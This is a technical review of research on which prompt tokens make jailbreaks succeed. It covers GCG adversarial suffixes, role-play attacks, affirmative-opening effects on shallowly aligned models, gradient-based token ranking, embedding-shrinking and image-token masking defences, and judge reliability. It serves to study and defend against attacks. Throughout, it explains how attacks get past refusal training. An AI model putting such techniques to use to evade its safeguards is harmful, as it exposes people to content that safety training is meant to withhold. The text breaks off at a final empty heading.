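# Which tokens make a jailbreak work: token ranking, embedding suppression, suffix compression and the open question of causal structure

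## How suffix jailbreaks work and what it means for a token to cause one

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its safety training would otherwise make it refuse. Some jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as a story in which a character explains something dangerous. Others end in an adversarial suffix, a string of apparent gibberish found by automated search. Both kinds consist of tokens, the fragments of text that a model takes as input, and several research groups have published methods that they claim identify the tokens a jailbreak depends on. To judge those claims, we need some idea of what a token does inside a model and a fairly strict definition of what it would mean for a token to cause something.

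### From prompt to reply

Before a model processes text, a fixed procedure splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, uses four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*), and other models split text differently. So a "responsible token" is a unit of one model's vocabulary and may not be a word that a human reader would point to. Given the prompt, the model computes each token's probability of coming next. Software then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next.

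Each token enters the model as an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned in training. Instead of just keeping or deleting a token in the text, an experimenter can multiply its embedding by one half, so that the token is only partly present. They can also calculate how much the output would change if the embedding changed by a tiny amount. This is the gradient, and much of the work on jailbreak tokens relies on it.

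Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the sum of the original embedding and all the layer outputs so far the residual stream. Layer $\ell$ updates it as $x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$, where $a_\ell$ is the output of the layer's attention part and $m_\ell$ is the output of its multilayer perceptron, a sub-network that handles each position separately. The value of the stream at one layer and one position is an activation. Information a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

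Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. An attention head reads from the residual stream of one token and writes to the residual stream of another. A position can read only from itself and earlier positions, so information moves only forward.

In a suffix jailbreak, the harmful request comes first and the suffix follows it. Then come the template tokens, fixed markers that the chat software inserts to show that the user's message has ended and the model's turn begins, and after them the reply. Because the request comes before the suffix, the suffix cannot alter anything the model computes at the request's positions. The model predicts the first token of its reply at the last template token, which is also the only prompt position with access to the entire prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) makes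 this point about the last input position in general. The suffix can influence the reply through the template tokens, but later reply tokens can also attend to the suffix directly, so the route has to be determined by experiment.

### Refusal and the affirmative opening

A model trained only to predict large amounts of text will continue a harmful request much as it continues anything else. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on preferences between answers until it declines such requests. Its refusals usually begin in the same few ways. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Google's Gemma model of the same period began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

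These stock phrases account for much of the models' safety behaviour. When Qi and colleagues began the replies of the Llama 2 base model, which had no safety training, with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful outputs fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. They also compared the safety-trained models with their base versions token by token along harmful answers, and found that the predictions differed mostly over the first few tokens. They call this shallow safety alignment. They suggest it arises because people do not write training examples in which an assistant begins a harmful answer and then breaks off to refuse. They add that if a model always opens with a refusal, training almost never penalises it for what it would have said otherwise.

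But if a reply begins with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is", a shallowly aligned model tends to carry on. In the same experiments, the rate at which the aligned models completed a harmful answer rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as the researchers supplied more of its opening. Those were small models from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones. The observation still shaped the field, because it gave researchers a simple stand-in for a jailbreak's success, the probability of an affirmative opening. A computer can calculate this probability from one pass through the model, without generating a full reply or having anyone read it.

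The probability that a model begins its response with a word like "Sure" is only a proxy for whether a jailbreak succeeds. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) includes a separate category for failed attacks in which the model first agrees to help and then refuses. A token that raises the probability of "Sure" may therefore affect only that word and not whether the jailbreak succeeds.

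### Optimised suffixes and fluent prompts

The best-known method for producing suffixes is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG uses gradients to search for strings that make the model more likely to begin its reply affirmatively. The search doesn't reward readability, and the suffixes usually look like gibberish. Some suffixes work on many requests besides the one they were produced for, and in 2023 some also worked on commercial chatbots that had not been used in the search.

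A GCG suffix is convenient for studying which tokens matter because it has a clear boundary and the same request without it serves as a control. However, no reader can say what any part of the suffix is for. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, describes two other features of these strings. They are statistically unusual, and an earlier measurement cited in the audit put nearly 90% of them above 1,000 on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. They are also fragile, and small random edits to their characters usually stop them from working.

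Role-play and story prompts differ on each of these counts. They read like normal requests and survive paraphrase. Pratap and colleagues define a "semantic" jailbreak partly by the absence of any compact stretch of tokens whose removal would neutralise it, because the harmful content is the meaning of the whole prompt. Since this is only a definition, one would still have to test whether a particular role-play prompt depends on a few tokens. Ranking the tokens is not enough, because a ranking method always produces a top-ranked token, whether or not the prompt depends on a few of them. Researchers also disagree about where to draw the line between the two kinds of prompt. Pratap and colleagues count AutoDAN and PAIR, two programs that generate more or less readable jailbreaks, as token-level attacks, while Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Token Highlighter*, class both as prompt-level.

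### How researchers count a success

Almost every result about jailbreak tokens is measured as a change in the attack success rate (ASR). ASR is the share of attack prompts that a judge, nearly always a program, counts as successful.

The simplest kind of judge is a keyword list. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes a typical one, which counts a reply as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of 30 refusal phrases, is at least ten characters long and is not an error message. Such a judge takes almost no compute and gives the same verdict every time, but it counts nonsense as a success and misses replies that apologise and then comply. Classifiers and language-model judges try to assess what the reply contains, but they can still confuse harmful text with a fulfilled harmful request. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical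 Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that these are different, since a reply can be abusive without answering the request or can give a dangerous answer politely.

Scores from different judges can differ by more than the effects researchers use the judges to measure. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests each, and scored the outcomes in three ways. Their rubric judge was a language model instructed to check for refusal and then rate how specific and convincing the answer was.

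| Judge | GCG on Llama 2 | GCG on Vicuna | GCG on Qwen3 | All eight attacks, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 34% | 90% | 74% | 68.3% |
| Trained classifier | 4% | 36% | 24% | 20.0% |
| Rubric judge | 18% | 34% | 28% | 26.8% |

The most extreme case was an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. It scored 96.0% by keyword and 2.7% by rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor an answer. The classifier differed from the keyword list in more than strictness. It found no successes in 150 attempts for an attack built on nested science-fiction stories, where the rubric judge found 56. The researchers acknowledge that they did not repeat the full experiment, that they claim no statistical significance, and that nobody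 has validated their rubric judge against human labels in this setting.

Comparisons with human labels also suggest that keyword lists are unreliable. In a test on 100 replies in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a keyword judge agreed with the human majority 62% of the time and counted as successful 53.2% of the replies that people had marked as failures. A GPT-4 judge agreed 92% of the time, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. Mu checked six more elaborate judges against two labelled sets. On the first, the best judge was 92.3% accurate, and two widely used ones, StrongReject and HarmBench, were 89.5% and 88.3% accurate. On the second, which left out all plain refusals and kept only the harder cases, one popular judge was right about only 64.7% of the replies it called successful.

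Whether a suffix works also depends partly on chance, because models usually sample their replies. Many studies count a request as broken if any of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1% and 90 attempts, this is about 60%.

The choice of judge can change which tokens appear to matter. Suppose an experimenter weakens a token and the model answers with incoherent text. A keyword judge still counts this as a successful jailbreak, so the token looks irrelevant, while a rubric judge counts it as a failure, so the token looks essential. A single refusal after an edit may also be due to chance if the original prompt worked only some of the time.

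### Testing for a cause

Lincroft and colleagues divide techniques for studying a model's internals into those that read the internal state and those that change it. Reading can show that a given layer contains some piece of information. Learning whether the model uses that information requires changing the internal state and checking whether the output changes.

A doorbell illustrates the terms "mediator", "necessary" and "sufficient". Pressing the button sends current down a wire, and the current rings the chime. The current is a mediator because the button affects the chime through it. If someone cuts the wire and pressing the button no longer rings the chime, the current in that wire was necessary. If someone connects a battery to the wire and the chime rings without a button press, the current is sufficient. Now suppose there are two parallel wires, each able to ring the chime alone.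 Each wire is sufficient but neither is necessary, because the bell still works when either one is cut. A person who cuts one wire at a time and repairs it before trying the next will wrongly conclude that the wiring does nothing.

These terms apply to jailbreaks with little change. A token or an internal signal is necessary if removing it makes this jailbreak fail. A set of tokens or signals is sufficient if its presence makes an otherwise failing attempt succeed. A mediator is an internal signal through which the prompt affects the reply. The main tool for finding mediators is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In an example that Lincroft and colleagues use, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation replaced by its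 counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts to "Paris", that activation was sufficient to change the answer in that context. If nothing changes, they conclude that the information was elsewhere, but it may have been in both places, as with the two-wire doorbell.

Methods for finding the tokens behind a jailbreak fall into three families. Ranking methods score every token and rank them by score. Token Highlighter, for example, uses the gradient of the probability that the model opens with an affirmative reply. A gradient score predicts the effect of a very small change to a token, but does not by itself test whether the token is necessary or sufficient. Suppression methods weaken or delete tokens and check whether the refusal returns, which tests necessity. Compression methods, such as Mask-GCG, prune an optimised suffix and check that the attack still works, which gives evidence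 about whether the remaining tokens are sufficient.

Token ranking, embedding suppression and suffix compression all operate on the prompt. The harder question is what happens inside the model between the prompt and the reply. There may be a bottleneck, a single mediator that is both necessary and sufficient for the jailbreak to succeed. A jailbreak may instead have redundant pathways, each able to carry it when the others are blocked. Or each jailbreak may have just one mediator, but different jailbreaks may have different ones. A list of important tokens is compatible with any of these possibilities. The difference matters to defenders because blocking one internal signal would stop every jailbreak that depends on it as a bottleneck, but would not stop a jailbreak that has a second pathway.

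## Ranking prompt tokens by gradient

Token Highlighter is a jailbreak defence that Hu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. It ranks the tokens in the user's message, then shrinks the embeddings of the top-ranked ones before the model answers. Hu and colleagues also recommend the ranking as a way to explain to users and developers which tokens made a prompt a jailbreak.

### The affirmation loss and the influence score

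The method relies on the tendency of jailbroken models to open with an agreeable phrase. Hu and colleagues fix one such phrase, $y$ = "Sure, I'd like to help you with this.", and compute how probable it is as the reply to a given prompt. If $x$ stands for the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the affirmation loss is

$$L(x) = -\log P(y \mid x).$$

$P(y \mid x)$ is a product with one factor per token of the sentence, so its logarithm is a sum. The loss is close to zero when the model is almost certain to produce the sentence, and large when the sentence is improbable. Computing the loss takes one pass through the model.

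A second pass, backwards through the network, gives the gradient of $\log P(y \mid x)$ at each token's embedding. If an embedding consists of 4,096 numbers, so does its gradient, and each one is the rate at which $\log P$ changes with the corresponding number in the embedding. The influence score of token $i$ is the length of this vector:

$$\mathrm{Influence}(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x) \rVert_2.$$

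Token Highlighter sorts the tokens in the user's message by this score and takes the top 25% as the critical set, so a 40-token message yields ten critical tokens. It excludes the template tokens, although the model predicts the first word of its reply at the last template token.

GCG uses nearly the same derivative as Token Highlighter. It differentiates the probability of an affirmative reply with respect to the choice of token at each position, and uses the result to choose substitutions to try. Token Highlighter uses its derivative to choose which tokens to suppress.

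Hu and colleagues consider Token Highlighter's single extra forward and backward pass a small overhead. *SelfGrader* (2026), which proposes a rival detector, recorded a latency of 27.8 seconds for Token Highlighter on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against 0.9 seconds with no defence. Much of the gap may come from the implementation, but it suggests that the number of passes is a poor guide to running time.

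### What the score measures

Chen (2025), who co-wrote Token Highlighter, accurately classes the method as sensitivity analysis in *Computational Safety for Generative AI*. If $g_i$ is the gradient at token $i$, moving the token's embedding by a tiny vector $\delta$ changes $\log P$ by about $g_i \cdot \delta$. For a step of fixed length, this change is greatest when $\delta$ points along $g_i$, where it equals $\lVert g_i \rVert \lVert \delta \rVert$. The influence score is therefore the largest effect on $\log P$, per unit of distance, that any tiny change to the embedding could have.

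But neither deleting a token nor shrinking its embedding makes that change. Shrinking moves the embedding only towards zero. Deleting or replacing the token makes a large change, and the gradient at the starting point may predict its effect poorly. A toy example shows how far the score can differ from the effect of an actual edit. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, and three tokens all have the embedding (2, 0). Halving these embeddings moves each by (−1, 0).

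| Token | Gradient | Influence score | Predicted change in log P on halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| C | (−1, 0) | 1 | +1 |

Token A ranks first, but halving its embedding has no effect to a first approximation. B and C tie, although halving B makes the affirmative sentence less likely and halving C makes it more likely. In a real prompt, C might be an alarming word that pushes the model towards refusal. The score can't distinguish such a word from one that pushes the model towards compliance, because the length of a vector has no sign. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding would keep the sign and match the direction in which shrinking moves a token, but Token Highlighter doesn't use it. A token with a low score may still matter, since a second token may have the same effect.

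The ranking carries some information. When Hu and colleagues shrank the top-ranked tokens, the average ASR on Vicuna fell from 73.0% to 14.2%, but it fell only to 55.0% when they shrank randomly chosen tokens.

The scores also depend on the sentence $y$. Hu and colleagues tried two replacements, a differently worded offer of help and the bare phrase "Here is". The ASR stayed between 14.2% and 14.5% on Vicuna and between 1.8% and 2.2% on Llama 2, which is good evidence that the defence doesn't depend on the exact wording of $y$. It is weaker evidence about the ranking, because they compared the defence's performance and not the tokens each sentence picked out. All three sentences also open a compliant reply. Testing a neutral sentence or a refusal would have shown whether the top-ranked tokens are specifically connected with compliance or affect whatever the model is about to write.

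Token Highlighter selects the top quarter of tokens in every prompt, including harmless ones. Hu and colleagues also tried 50% and 75%, which made the model's answers to ordinary questions worse. *Attention Slipping* (2025) kept 25% when it ran Token Highlighter on four models as a comparison. The 25% figure is not based on the number of tokens a jailbreak depends on.

Ranking within a prompt also discards the absolute size of the gradients, which may be informative. Chen describes an experiment on Vicuna with 100 GCG prompts and 100 ordinary ones, in which adding random noise to the token embeddings soon brought refusals back for the GCG prompts but hardly affected the ordinary ones. The experiment identified refusals by keyword, so some of the non-refusals may have been nonsense. Gradient Cuff, an earlier detector by the same three researchers, uses this difference. It flags a prompt when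 the gradient of the model's refusal rate, rather than of a fixed sentence, exceeds a threshold. Token Highlighter has no threshold, so its critical set can't be used to tell whether a prompt is a jailbreak.

### Which tokens came out on top

Hu and colleagues inspected the critical sets of a few prompts by eye and present three examples of each kind. In the GCG examples, every highlighted token was in the suffix rather than in the harmful request before it. This is unlikely to be chance, since nine tokens picked at random from a 36-token prompt with a 20-token suffix would all fall in the suffix about once in 560 tries.

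However, the suffix tokens may have large gradients for reasons other than causing the jailbreak. GCG selected them for their effect on the probability of an affirmative opening, and the score differentiates almost the same quantity. The suffix is also the part of the message closest to the reply, which could affect its gradients. A harmless string of the same length in the same place would have been a useful control, but Hu and colleagues don't report one. Even without these problems, a critical set confined to the suffix doesn't show which suffix tokens the attack needs. Running the same request without its suffix already shows that the suffix as a whole matters.

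The second group of examples came from TAP, a program in which one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until another complies. These prompts are fluent prose. The highlighted tokens were in the role-play set-up (such as a private investigator), the surrounding story, the pretext of writing a dialogue or report, and instructions to begin the reply with "Sure, here is". A human reader would probably mark the same passages. But "Sure, here is" is very close to $y$, so the instruction to begin with it would score highly even if it made no difference and the model had complied because of the role-play.

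In ordinary questions and in harmful requests with no jailbreak added, the highlighted tokens were words such as "How", "What" and "Please", along with question marks and full stops. Hu and colleagues interpret them as marking a question or a command. Position can't fully explain the ranking, since "How" and "Please" usually come first. In a plain harmful request, the top-ranked tokens also weren't the ones naming the harm. That would make sense if the score reflects how a reply is likely to begin more than whether the request is dangerous. The punctuation may not be noise, because *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) found that part of the signal controlling refusal can be located at an instruction's punctuation tokens in a model's middle layers.

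### Images and the first-token problem

*Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies a closely related score to images. A vision-language model converts an image into a sequence of embeddings, called image tokens, and processes them together with the text. The paper studies attacks that alter an image's pixels, often too slightly for people to notice, so that the model gives a reply the attacker wants. Some of these replies are jailbreaks, while others include a malicious link or leak the user's question.

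Before ranking tokens, Zhang and colleagues tested whether such attacks depend on particular ones. They replaced a short run of neighbouring image tokens with zeros, measured the ASR, moved the window along and repeated. At most positions the attack on Qwen2-VL, an open-weight model, worked as before, but over a few narrow stretches the ASR dropped sharply. This experiment tests whether tokens are necessary for the attack. They also conclude that the critical tokens would be sufficient on their own, but they didn't test this by keeping those tokens and blanking out the rest.

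Testing every window is too slow for a working defence, so Zhang and colleagues turned to gradients. They rejected the gradient of the log-probability of the attacker's whole target text, which is Token Highlighter's score with a different $y$, because it takes too much computation. (A defender wouldn't normally know the target text anyway.) The gradient for the first token of the reply alone takes less computation, but it is unreliable when the attack leaves that token unchanged, for instance when both the normal reply and the malicious one begin with "I".

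The reason lies in how a model converts raw scores into probabilities. Let $z_\tau$ be the raw score of token $\tau$ and $\pi(\tau)$ its probability. Then

$$\nabla \log \pi(\tau) = \nabla z_\tau - \sum_{\tau'} \pi(\tau')\, \nabla z_{\tau'}.$$

When $\pi(\tau)$ is close to 1, the sum is nearly equal to $\nabla z_\tau$ and the two terms cancel. The model already assigns "I" nearly all the probability, so small changes to the image have almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gradients for the attacked and clean images then differ only by an amount proportional to the size of the perturbation, and they infer that the ranking mostly reflects ordinary image content. The proof doesn't fully support that inference, because the same cancellation makes the clean gradient nearly zero too, so a small difference could still decide the order.

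The same arithmetic applies to Token Highlighter. If a jailbreak has made the model almost certain to start with "Sure", that word adds almost nothing to the gradient, so the influence scores mostly reflect what would make the later words of the fixed sentence more or less likely.

Zhang and colleagues get around the problem by leaving output probabilities out of the score. They take $h_1$, the vector in the last hidden layer from which the model predicts its first reply token, and score image token $j$ by how sensitive the length of $h_1$ is to that token's embedding $e_j$:

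$$s_j = \big\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \lVert h_1 \rVert_2 \big\rVert_2.$$

This formula does not include a target sentence. The ordering theorem states that, when the attack preserves the first token, ranking by $s_j$ gives the same order as ranking by the gradient of the full target text, apart from errors on the scale of the perturbation. The proof assumes that the model gives its first token a probability close to 1, that the attack succeeds, that the perturbation is small and that the model is almost linear around the attacked image. It depends most on two further assumptions.

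One is that the image affects the rest of the reply mainly through $h_1$. This assumes a bottleneck, which is hard to reconcile with how transformers work. The last layer's output at a position is used only to choose the next token, and here that token is the same with or without the attack. Later reply tokens get their information from earlier layers and can attend to the image tokens directly. Still, $h_1$ might be a useful indicator of what those earlier layers contain.

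The other assumption is hidden-state alignment, which means that a small change to $h_1$ most affects the probability of the remaining target text when it is approximately along the direction of $h_1$ itself, so that only the vector's length matters. This is a strong claim, because two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Zhang and colleagues don't measure the alignment, and once it is granted, the theorem follows in a few lines. In practice, the support for the score comes from their experiments.

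### What masking the selected tokens achieved

The defence zeroes the 5% of image tokens with the highest scores. Zhang and colleagues chose this share because masking more tokens reduced ASR only slightly further and hurt performance on ordinary tasks. The ASRs below come from their main tests, with a language model as judge.

| Attack | No defence | Top 5% masked |
|---|---|---|
| VMA (five malicious goals) on Qwen2-VL | 90.5% | 0.0% |
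| VMA on Phi-3-Vision | 99.1% | 1.6% |
| VMA on LLaVA-v1.5 | 99.6% | 1.3% |
| Jailbreak images, four limits on pixel changes | 68.2–97.3% | 0.0–0.9% |
| BAP (alters image and text) | 30.9% | 20.9% |
| UMK (alters image and text) | 98.2% | 24.6% |
| JPS (alters image and text) | 99.1% | 10.0% |

These reductions are very large for attacks confined to the image. They hold even for jailbreak images with no limit on pixel changes, where the theorem's small-perturbation assumption fails, so the theorem can't explain them. The defence is less effective against attacks that also alter the text, presumably because masking image tokens leaves the altered text in place.

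The hidden-state score improves on the first-token gradient by less than the theory might suggest. When the attack changed the first token, masking by either score left an ASR of 0.9%. When the attack preserved the first token, which is the case the hidden-state score was designed for, masking left an ASR of 30.9% with the first-token gradient and 24.6% with the hidden-state score. Zhang and colleagues also tested two published attacks that steer the opening of the reply. For UltraBreak, the ASR fell from 71.5% to 13.1% with the first-token gradient and to 7.9% with the hidden-state score. For JPS, in this larger test, it fell from 97.7% to 31.5% and 20.2%, respectively. The first-token gradient was supposed to fail, but masking by it accounted for most of the reduction, which fits the gap between the proof and the inference drawn from it. Neither comparison includes masking random tokens,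 although the sliding-window experiment suggests that masking most image tokens would have had little effect.

Masking lowered Qwen2-VL's score on MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, from 62.3 to 56.8, and its accuracy at recognising very small objects in large images from 67.6% to 61.8%. The average running time rose only from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also optimised new jailbreak images to get past the defence. The strongest reached an ASR of 19.1% under the tighter of two limits on pixel changes and 31.8% under the looser one. These images worked even after the model had lost its top-ranked tokens, so dependence on a few high-scoring tokens seems to be a feature of attacks that weren't optimised against this defence, rather than a requirement for every successful image attack.

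## Shrinking the embeddings of top-ranked tokens

Once Token Highlighter has ranked the tokens in a message, it weakens the top quarter, which tests whether the jailbreak needs them. Hu and colleagues call this operation Soft Removal. It multiplies the embedding $x_i$ of each token in the critical set $Q$ by a factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and leaves the other embeddings alone:

$$x_i' = \begin{cases}\beta x_i & \text{if token } i \text{ is in } Q\\ x_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

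Earlier defences deleted suspicious tokens, which stopped many jailbreaks but made the models considerably worse at answering ordinary questions. Hu and colleagues proposed shrinking the tokens' embeddings as a compromise. They set the scaling factor β to 0.3 on Vicuna-7B and 0.5 on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

The ranking and the shrinking can be used separately. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) uses the same influence score to find answers that an attacker has planted in retrieved documents. Ben-Tov and colleagues shrink the signals that attention carries between tokens rather than token embeddings.

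### How well the defence worked

Hu and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection released with GCG, and turned each into a jailbreak with six attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, AIM and a many-shot attack. AIM is a hand-written role-play template into which the user pastes a request. The many-shot attack precedes the request with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful questions. An attack counted as a success if Llama-Guard-2, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled the reply unsafe.

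To measure how much shrinking the embeddings worsens replies to ordinary users, they ran the 805 harmless instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard benchmark. GPT-4 compared each reply with one from an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 chose the reply being tested.

On Vicuna, the average ASR fell from 73.0% to 14.2%, but the win rate also fell, from 77.2% to 69.8%. On Llama 2, the average ASR fell from 11.5% to 1.8% and the win rate from 76.3% to 74.7%. But five of the six attacks already worked less than 10% of the time on Llama 2, so its results are informative only about GCG, where the ASR fell from 50% to 1%.

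The rival defence Semantic Smoothing, which has the model answer summaries of the prompt, had a slightly lower ASR on Vicuna (13.2%), but its win rate was only 30.1%. The closest competitor that kept the model useful was Gradient Cuff. Hu and colleagues give its average ASR as 24.3% in the main text, but the appendix to the extended version gives 40.8%, and only the appendix figure matches the average of the six per-attack results listed there. If 40.8% is correct, Token Highlighter's reduction in ASR would be 83% larger than Gradient Cuff's, instead of the 21% they claim.

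A lower ASR here means that the model produced fewer unsafe replies, not necessarily that it refused more often. If shrinking made the model misread the request and write something harmless, or write nonsense, Llama-Guard-2 would probably classify the reply as safe. Hu and colleagues show refusals to two defended prompts, one from GCG and one from TAP, but don't report how many of the safe replies were refusals. The win rate suggests that Vicuna could still answer most ordinary questions sensibly, but it doesn't measure how well the model understood a jailbreak prompt with a quarter of its tokens shrunk.

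### The random-token control

A fall in ASR doesn't by itself show that the ranking found the right tokens, because shrinking any quarter of the prompt might have stopped the attack. The control that shrinks randomly chosen tokens, which Hu and colleagues call Random Soft Removal, addresses this. They list no separate settings for it, so it presumably used the same share of tokens and the same β. These are the ASRs on Vicuna, with the win rate in the last row:

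| Attack | No defence | Random tokens shrunk | Top-ranked tokens shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 87% | 49% | 14% |
| AutoDAN | 89% | 72% | 1% |
| PAIR | 48% | 50% | 27% |
| TAP | 63% | 55% | 38% |
| Many-shot | 66% | 29% | 0% |
| AIM | 85% | 75% | 5% |
| Average ASR | 73.0% | 55.0% | 14.2% |
| Win rate | 77.2% | 74.3% | 69.8% |

Each ASR comes from 100 prompts and one random seed, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall result is clear. Shrinking random tokens accounts for 18 points of the 59-point fall in average ASR, and the other 41 depend on which tokens the method shrinks. This is the best evidence that the influence score identifies tokens that matter to a jailbreak.

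Against GCG, shrinking the embeddings of random tokens achieved much of the reduction in ASR that shrinking those of top-ranked tokens did, as one would expect from the fragility of GCG's suffixes. On Llama 2 it achieved nearly all of it. The ASR fell from 50% to 3% with random tokens and to 1% with top-ranked ones, a difference of two prompts. That experiment therefore provides almost no support for the ranking, even though the defence worked very well.

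The ranking made the largest difference for AutoDAN and AIM, whose prompts are readable prose. This is consistent with how Pratap and colleagues define semantic jailbreaks, which is partly by the lack of a compact critical stretch. A quarter of a long prompt is not a compact stretch, and the top-ranked tokens may be scattered through the prompt. The AIM result rests on less evidence than it appears to in the table, because all 100 prompts share one template. It mostly shows that this template stops working when the embeddings of its top-ranked tokens are shrunk.

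Token Highlighter may outperform the random control simply because it shrinks more suffix tokens. In a 36-token prompt with a 20-token suffix, it shrinks nine tokens. If the top-ranked tokens are all in the suffix, as in the published GCG examples, all nine are suffix tokens, whereas a random choice of nine includes only five on average. A comparison with random choices from the suffix alone would test whether the score identifies the important tokens within it.

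Shrinking top-ranked tokens lowered Vicuna's win rate by 7.4 points, compared with only 2.9 for random tokens. This counts against Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the share of tokens shrunk and the value of β may matter more for preserving the model's usefulness than which tokens are chosen. The difference fits the suspicion that the score partly selects tokens that matter to any reply, harmful or not.

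### How much shrinking it takes

One way to allow for that damage is to compare settings with similar win rates. Hu and colleagues varied both β and the share of tokens they shrank, which they call α. Each cell gives Vicuna's average ASR followed by its win rate:

| Share of tokens shrunk (α) | β = 0.5 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 59.7% / 77.2% | 46.3% / 75.1% | 14.2% / 69.8% |
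| 50% | 54.5% / 75.7% | 33.5% / 73.3% | 8.0% / 58.8% |
| 75% | 50.7% / 75.6% | 21.0% / 69.1% | 9.7% / 46.4% |

Random shrinking gave an ASR of 55.0% and a win rate of 74.3%. Two of the ranked settings have win rates within about a point of that, and their ASRs are 46.3% and 33.5%. So for roughly equal damage to ordinary answers, the ranking lowered the ASR by somewhere between 9 and 22 points. This is a real advantage, but it is much smaller than the 41 points in the headline comparison. (A full comparison would also vary β for the random tokens, which Hu and colleagues didn't do.)

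The results also depend heavily on β. With the top quarter of tokens at half strength (β = 0.5), AutoDAN and PAIR worked exactly as often as with no defence, and AIM worked slightly more often, at 88%. Only GCG and the many-shot prompts, which in this test were partly gibberish, became much less effective. AIM still worked 85% of the time at β = 0.4, but only 5% at β = 0.3. The choice of β therefore determines whether AIM appears to depend on its top-ranked tokens.

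Hu and colleagues' setting for Vicuna is just past this sudden drop. They say they picked it to balance ASR against win rate, and its results in the grid are identical to the headline results, so they seem to have chosen β using the same prompts they used to report the defence's performance. This probably makes the defence look somewhat better than it is, and the 14.2% may not carry over to new prompts, but it doesn't affect the comparison between attacks.

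A good β on one model doesn't guarantee good results on others either. *Attention Slipping*, by the same three researchers, applied Token Highlighter to jailbreak prompts that had all succeeded on four newer models. With β = 0.5, an average of 48% still worked, ranging from 25% on Gemma 2 to 76% on Mistral. The researchers chose β = 0.5 because it brought the ASR closest to that of a new defence they were proposing, so Token Highlighter could have reached lower ASRs. The average win rate barely changed (82.9%, against 83.2% with no defence).

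In a separate test on GCG prompts, Token Highlighter lowered β in steps to 0.125. The ASR fell on all four models, and the last prompt token attended more to the harmful request. The paper suggests that the method works partly by restoring this attention. The two changes occurred together, but the increase in attention may not be why the jailbreaks failed. Attention weights across the prompt must sum to one, so disturbing the suffix could raise the request's share even if the jailbreaks failed for another reason.

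### A safety reminder and adaptive attacks

Hu and colleagues also combined Token Highlighter with Self Reminder, a defence that adds instructions to be responsible and avoid harmful content. On Vicuna, Self Reminder alone had an ASR of 42.7% and a win rate of 68.4%.

| Self Reminder with Token Highlighter | ASR | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 36.2% | 65.3% |
| β = 0.4 | 24.8% | 59.9% |
| β = 0.3 | 2.3% | 53.6% |
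| β = 0.2 | 1.5% | 32.8% |

The paper presents the combination as an improvement on Self Reminder, and it is. But at β = 0.5 and β = 0.4 the combination did worse on both measures than Token Highlighter alone at β = 0.3. It was worthwhile only at β = 0.3, where it almost eliminated successful attacks but made the model considerably less useful. AIM's ASR again dropped sharply, from 57% at β = 0.4 to zero at β = 0.3. At β = 0.4, adding the reminder lowered AutoDAN's ASR from 51% to 33%, so whether a jailbreak still works after a given amount of shrinking depends on the surrounding instructions as well as on its own tokens.

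They then designed versions of GCG and TAP that take the defence into account. Against Token Highlighter on Vicuna, adaptive GCG raised the ASR by about 10 percentage points and adaptive TAP by 4. On Llama 2, the increases were 2 points for GCG and 1 point for TAP. Hu and colleagues call these increases minor, and they are small compared with GCG's 87% ASR on undefended Vicuna.

I would not infer much about causes from the adaptive attack results, though. A successful attack shows that a jailbreak can work with its top-ranked tokens weakened, and about ten more prompts in every hundred did so on Vicuna. If an attack fails, it may be because no such prompt exists or because the search did not find it.

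### Why the ranking does not predict the effect of shrinking

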